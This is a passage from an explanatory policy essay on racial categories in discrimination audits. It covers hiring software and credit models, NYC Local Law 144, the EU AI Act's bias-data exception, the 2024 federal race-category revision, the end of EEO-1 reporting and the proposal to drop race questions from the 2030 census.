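He applied the two definitions to an earlier experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, to see whether Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates. They did according to the within-race effect, but the all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero. The choice of definition can therefore change the conclusion drawn from real data, and the right definition cannot be determined from the data. A researcher who varies the name on a résumé has less control, because the name may also change what employers assume about class or neighbourhood.

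The remaining disagreement is much narrower. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to settle what a category consists of, and when acting on it is wrong, before they measure discrimination. Leavitt agrees that the choice of which causal effect to measure needs a substantive defence, but denies that this is a reason to give up causal methods.

### The case for using the categories

The main argument for racial categories in audits is that people who discriminate use them. A landlord who turns away Black callers does not distinguish between Ethiopians, Jamaicans and African Americans, so an audit that groups them together matches what he does. Broad categories also make gaps easier to detect. Suppose an employer selects 50% of 300 White applicants and 38% of 300 Black applicants. The 12-point gap is about three standard errors, which is strong evidence. If the auditor splits the Black applicants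 into six groups of 50 with the same selection rate, each gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, and a test of any one group would probably miss it.

The argument is weaker when the discrimination follows other lines, such as skin tone or accent.

Racial categories are also necessary for some remedies. American hospitals could restore lost waiting time to Black kidney patients only because records showed who was Black. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) accepts that race is socially constructed, but argues that giving up racial measurement would leave important biases in AI systems undetectable. It describes a widely used system that estimates people's race as probabilities and protects the data with privacy techniques. This reduces the risk of someone misusing individual records, but does not answer the worry about reification, since the estimates still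 rest on racial categories.

The evidence for that worry is indirect. Benthall and Haynes call the effect of their own design on racial politics a hypothesis that would need a long study to test, and the same is true of the effect of ordinary audits. Saperstein and Penner found that people's recorded race shifts with their social position, but Kramer, DeFina and Hannon argued in 2016 that measurement error could explain the result. Researchers in Hungary did find that people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when they were poor, but neither that study nor Saperstein and Penner's examined audits.

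Experiments on how people react to racial statistics provide more relevant evidence. In 2014 Rebecca Hetey and Jennifer Eberhardt showed white voters in California photographs of prisoners. Those who saw a higher share of Black prisoners were less willing to sign a petition to soften a harsh sentencing law. Publishing statistics on a racial gap can therefore have unwelcome effects on people who see them. But the experiment does not show that the statistics made anyone think of race as more natural, and the same risk applies to any report of racial inequality, however carefully its writers define race.

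### The case for colour-blind treatment

Supporters of colour-blindness think that institutions should treat people without regard to race. In *The End of Race Politics* (2024), the writer Coleman Hughes defends this principle for both public policy and private life, and prefers to help disadvantaged people based on class. On this view, people deserve to be judged as individuals, and income identifies need more directly than race does. Supporters can also point out that governments have used official racial records for purposes that the people in them never agreed to.

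Colour-blindness also avoids the separate cut-offs for each race that some group fairness methods need, which may lead to different decisions for two people with the same score. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued in 2018 that if the scores are accurate, applying one cut-off to everyone is usually better, and that enforcing equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Their argument supports using a single cut-off but does not support removing race from every formula, since a model sometimes needs race as an input to be equally accurate for everyone.

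The usual objection is that a system can discriminate without a race column. Ferrara notes that other data can stand in for race, as when a lender's model learns from records shaped by redlining, the past refusal of loans in minority neighbourhoods. In a test he describes, the auditor calculates how much each input, such as income or postcode, contributed to each person's result, then trains a second model to guess people's race from those contributions alone. If the second model guesses better than chance, the system is treating the groups differently, even if it selects them at equal rates. For example, one input might favour a group and another count against it, so that the two cancel out.

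Many supporters of colour-blindness would reject this standard as too strict. If income predicts repayment and differs by race, a lender that uses income alone would probably fail the test. Ferrara's work also includes a less demanding test for rankings, which checks whether race is still linked to a person's rank after accounting for relevant facts such as education.

Both tests require data on people's race. A lender can collect that data and still make colour-blind decisions, by keeping race out of its lending model and storing it in a separate file for audits. People who want colour-blind decisions but oppose collecting the data have to trust that the system is colour-blind or rely on someone else's estimates of race.

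## Laws that require, forbid or withdraw racial categories, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, governments have adopted opposing policies on whether auditors should have racial data. New York City requires employers to publish selection-rate ratios by race for some hiring software. The European Union forbids software that infers people's race from their bodies, but lets developers use racial data to look for bias. The US government expanded its list of racial categories in 2024, but since 2025 it has delayed the new list, moved to stop collecting some racial data, and dropped rules that gave companies a reason to test for racial gaps.

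### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers software that scores or sorts job applicants and weighs heavily in the employer's decision. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates a selection-rate ratio for each sex, for each racial group on the EEO-1 form, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. For tools that give scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the sample's median.

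The scoring rate can differ a lot from the rate at which employers select applicants. For example, a tool might score 1,000 people, and the employer might interview only the 100 with the highest scores.

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Ratio | Interviewed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 330 (55%) | 1.00 | 72 (12%) | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 88 (44%) | 0.80 | 10 (5%) | 0.42 |
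| Asian | 200 | 82 (41%) | 0.75 | 18 (9%) | 0.75 |

The published ratio for Black applicants would be 0.80, though they are less than half as likely as White applicants to get an interview. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish 0.42 and keep using the tool, but anyone who wanted to sue could then use that figure as evidence.

The city does not let auditors infer race, so the ratios cover only applicants whose race is on record. This avoids errors in estimating race from names and addresses, but it leaves out people who skip the race question.

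Few employers seem to comply. Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in 2024 that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. Some of the other employers may not use such software. Others may have decided that their tool does not influence hiring decisions enough for the law to cover it, which in practice they can judge for themselves. An employer with an embarrassing ratio therefore has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

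The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as a photograph of the face, to infer their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A research team may label such photographs by race to test face software, as FairFace did, but a shop may not use a model trained on those labels to guess the race of its customers. Guessing race from a surname falls outside the ban because a surname is not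 biometric data, though European data protection law restricts the practice.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids organizations to process data on racial or ethnic origin. The AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring software, when they strictly need the data to find and correct bias. They qualify only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. Developers must limit reuse, control and document who has access, and not share the data with other parties. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and must record why they needed it.

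In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organizations that use them, and relaxing "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a version that kept "strictly necessary". They also postponed the main duties for systems such as hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027.

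The Act contains no list of races, so European auditors have to choose their own categories, and a Dutch auditor and an Italian one may reasonably choose different groups. New York's rule sets the categories, which makes audits comparable.

### The 2024 revision of Directive 15

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised the federal racial categories for the first time since 1997.

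| | 1997 standard | 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | One on race, one on Hispanic origin | One on "race and/or ethnicity" |
| Minimum categories | Five races, two ethnicities | Seven |
| Hispanic people | An ethnicity, alongside any race | A category on the same list |
| Middle Eastern and North African people | White | A separate category |
| Possible answers | 62 | 127 |

People may mark as many categories as they like. The revision also tells agencies to ask for more detailed categories, such as Lebanese or Chinese, unless they have a good reason not to.

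The questions were merged mainly because many Latinos did not see themselves in the list of races. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), an NPR report, "Some other race" had become their preferred answer, which made it harder to enforce laws against discrimination. In 2020, about 26 million Hispanic people, more than two in five, gave it as their only race. Some researchers worry that the merged question will undercount Afro-Latinos. A Black Dominican who would have answered both old questions may now mark only "Hispanic or Latino" and not be counted in the Black total.

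OMB first gave agencies until September 2025 to publish plans for changing their forms, and until March 2029 to make the changes. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports that OMB moved the deadline for the plans to March 2026 and then to March 2027, and extended the deadline for the changes to September 2029.

The Census Bureau (2024) had planned to use the new question in the 2030 census and in the American Community Survey, its largest survey. In May 2026 it dropped the new question from the 2027 survey, citing OMB's latest extension. A field test for the 2030 census that ended in August 2026 also used the 2020 questions. The League of Women Voters objected that the Bureau's own research supported the new question. The Arab American Institute signed the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' protest against the decision, *The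 American Community Survey (ACS) and Puerto Rico Community Survey (PRCS)* (2026).

Some agencies have already switched to the new form, which creates a mismatch like the one in death rates. They can count Middle Eastern people separately, but the survey that would supply the population figures still counts Middle Eastern people as White.

### The Harvard ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. One of its reasons was that the universities' racial categories were too crude to measure the diversity they wanted. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "Asian" lumped together South and East Asians, that "Hispanic" was arbitrary or undefined, and that Middle Eastern applicants had no category. North Carolina's lawyer had told the Court that he did not know how the university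 classified them. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch traced the categories to the federal officials who drew them up in the 1970s.

The ruling concerned decisions about applicants and did not forbid collecting racial statistics. Its criticism of the categories could justify either improving them or abolishing them. The 2024 revision partly improved them by adding the missing category for Middle Eastern people. The Trump administration has relied on the ruling while delaying that revision.

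### Disparate impact and credit

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing laws against disparate impact. The order's main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will hire by race to avoid it, even though the law promises equal treatment of individuals. In June 2026 the Justice Department added, in an opinion on whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional, that nearly every employment practice has some adverse effect on some group.

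That is true of small differences, but agencies have generally required a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or a statistically significant gap, and employers can defend a practice by showing that the job requires it. The risk of covert quotas remains, because a company may find it cheaper to adjust its hiring than to defend its test in a lawsuit.

Congress wrote liability for disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases in 2025, but workers can still bring them in court. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money.

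Since 21 July 2026, the federal rules on equal credit opportunity have no longer recognized disparate impact, though they still forbid intentional discrimination. The government's 2013 case against Ally Financial relied on the results of Ally's dealer-markup policy, so regulators could hardly bring it in that form now. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which covers disparate impact under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling.

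### The end of EEO-1 reports

The EEOC voted 2–1 on 21 July 2026 to propose ending the annual workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966, and held a hearing in August. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commission approved the change on 8 December, again by 2–1.

The reports may already have stopped in practice. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* notes that the agency did not open its filing system in May 2026 as expected. Congress could vote to overturn the rule, but Mondaq's *EEOC Filing Signals Likely End to EEO-1 Reporting* notes that this would require the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

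The EEOC (2026) argues in its proposal that the form's categories are arbitrary, and gives good examples. The first form, in 1966, did not include people from the Indian subcontinent in any of its minority groups. Instructions for state, local and school employers in 1973 and 1974 classed them as White. "Spanish American" became "Spanish Surnamed American" and then "Hispanic", with a different definition each time. The proposal also quotes cases that Gorsuch collected, in which officials denied Hispanic status to a person with one Mexican grandparent and granted it to a Sephardic Jew whose ancestors had fled Spain centuries earlier.

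It adds that data on five or six broad groups cannot reveal discrimination within a group, such as an employer favouring Koreans over Indians. This is correct, but ending the form does not make comparisons within a group possible, and it removes the comparisons between groups.

The constitutional argument is weaker. Courts apply their strictest test to government actions that classify people by race. The EEOC says that requiring employers to sort their workers by race on a form is such an action, and that the reports are too sweeping to pass the test because most employers who file them face no complaint. But courts have treated counting people by race differently from acting on race. In 1964 the Supreme Court affirmed a ruling that struck down Virginia's separate voter lists for Black and white people but let the state record race on divorce decrees for its statistics. In 2000 a federal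 judge in Texas upheld the census race question.

The EEOC is also concerned that employers may misuse the figures. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 some companies published their figures and rewarded managers for meeting diversity targets. Such rewards can be illegal. In one case the proposal cites, an appeals court held that a jury could reasonably find that a hospital company had fired a white male executive because of his race or sex during a diversity drive. The EEOC also says in the proposal that an employer with balanced numbers may mistakenly assume it has done nothing wrong.

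Brightmine's *EEO-1 Reporting Likely to End* (2026) gives the EEOC's estimate that EEO-1 reporting costs employers nearly $275 million, or roughly $2,500 for each of the 110,000 companies the agency expected to file. The agency spends almost $4 million a year on the data.

Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the change, said that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" but would make it harder to prove. Lucas replies that the EEOC can still demand racial data when it investigates an employer. But investigators also used the reports to choose which employers to investigate. Karla Gilbride, the agency's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that the work would become slower and less efficient without the reports. A rejected applicant rarely knows the race of everyone the company hired, so some employers with very racially lopsided workforces will never attract a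 complaint.

### The proposal for the 2030 census

The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), published on 10 September, proposes to bar questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. It describes race as an "immaterial" characteristic and says that the count should be "colorblind". The Bureau argues that the Constitution requires the census only to count the people in each state, in order to divide House seats among the states. The proposal would also exclude most noncitizens without green cards from that count.

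The Constitution does not require a race question. It is less clear how the question distorts the count, since the Census Bureau still counts people who leave it blank. The count has also long been used for other purposes, including drawing voting districts. Hands Off Our Census' *Write your comment* (2026), a guide for opponents of the proposal, quotes the Bureau's earlier statement that agencies need the answers "to monitor compliance with the anti-discrimination provisions" of civil rights laws.

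The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that the Bureau received nearly 150,000 comments by the deadline of 2 November, most of them opposed. Forty-five House Republicans wrote in support and 153 House Democrats against. More than 200 advocacy groups joined an objection led by the Leadership Conference. The American Statistical Association and the National Congress of American Indians also filed comments. Before the 1960 census, the American Civil Liberties Union wanted the race question removed. Most civil rights groups now defend it because lawyers have used the answers to prove discrimination for six decades. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organization, says it relies on census data to investigate and win voting rights cases.

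By early December the Bureau had not issued a final rule. It must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions by 1 April 2028. Michigan Public reports that the plan will probably face lawsuits and that a new administration could reverse it in 2029, though that would leave little time to change the forms.

### What auditors would lose

| Audit | Source of race labels | Population figures it needs | Federal law behind it |
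|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | Employers' records of applicants' answers | Only to compare applicants with the local workforce | Disparate impact, through workers' own lawsuits |
| Car loans and credit cards | Estimates from surnames and addresses | Census counts by neighbourhood | Intentional discrimination only, since July 2026 |
| Mortgages | Applicants' answers or staff guesses | None for approval rates | Disparate impact, under the Fair Housing Act |
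| Death rates | Death certificates | Census counts by race | None |

The census proposal would affect hiring audits least, because an auditor compares applicants with each other. But these audits depend on employers continuing to ask applicants for their race. Many employers asked partly because they had to file the EEO-1, and a company that no longer files it may decide that collecting the answers only creates legal risk.

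Audits of car loans and credit cards would lose the most, because they have already lost much of their legal purpose and the census proposal would gradually make their race labels less accurate. Without a race question in the 2030 census, auditors would still be using 2020 counts in the late 2030s. BISG gave the applicant called Jackson a 28% chance of being Black in a neighbourhood where the census had counted 3,400 White and 200 Black residents. If 800 White residents have since left and 800 Black people have moved in, up-to-date counts would give 71%.

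The American Community Survey would still ask about race, but it cannot fully replace the census. In Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), the census consultant Lowenthal explains that the survey is not designed to count the population and that the census supplies the benchmark. The survey reaches only a small share of households each year, so its figures for a single neighbourhood are imprecise. The Bureau also adjusts its results to match population estimates by race, which start from the previous census. These estimates correct for groups that answer the survey less often, but they become less accurate the longer it has been since a full count. Private surveys also depend on the census. The Insights Association's *Dropping Race and Ethnicity Questions from 2030 Census* (2026), a protest from the market research industry, warns that losing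 the questions would "hobble" its work.

Death rates would also become less reliable. Funeral directors would still record race, but the deaths of American Indians in 2035 would have to be divided by a population projected from 2020. That group's recorded numbers have changed more from one census to the next than any other group's, so its projection would be the least reliable, and its death certificates are already the least reliable.

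Auditors would still have some data. Lenders must report the race of mortgage applicants. Researchers can use the American Community Survey datasets that replaced the Adult dataset, though these still classify Middle Eastern people as White. Tests of face software by country of birth or skin colour do not depend on the census.

### State laws that remain

Several states still require racial data or forbid disparate impact. California employers with at least 100 workers must report pay by race, sex and job category. Brightmine lists similar demographic reporting laws in Illinois and Massachusetts, and one in Colorado that takes effect in July 2027. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover automated tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a stand-in for race.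 California applied its employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools in October 2025, and a company's bias testing can count in its favour.

Some of these laws rely on the federal system that the EEOC is dismantling. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements*, Illinois requires companies to submit their racial data on an EEO-1. Massachusetts asks employers for a copy of the form. These states will have to write their own versions or keep using one that no federal agency updates.

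Local Law 144 has a similar problem. It defines its racial groups as those that employers must report under section 1602.7 of the federal employment rules, which the EEOC's proposal would delete. A court would probably read the law as keeping the old list, but an employer who does not want to publish its ratios could argue that no categories are left to report. The city council could settle the question by writing the list into the law.
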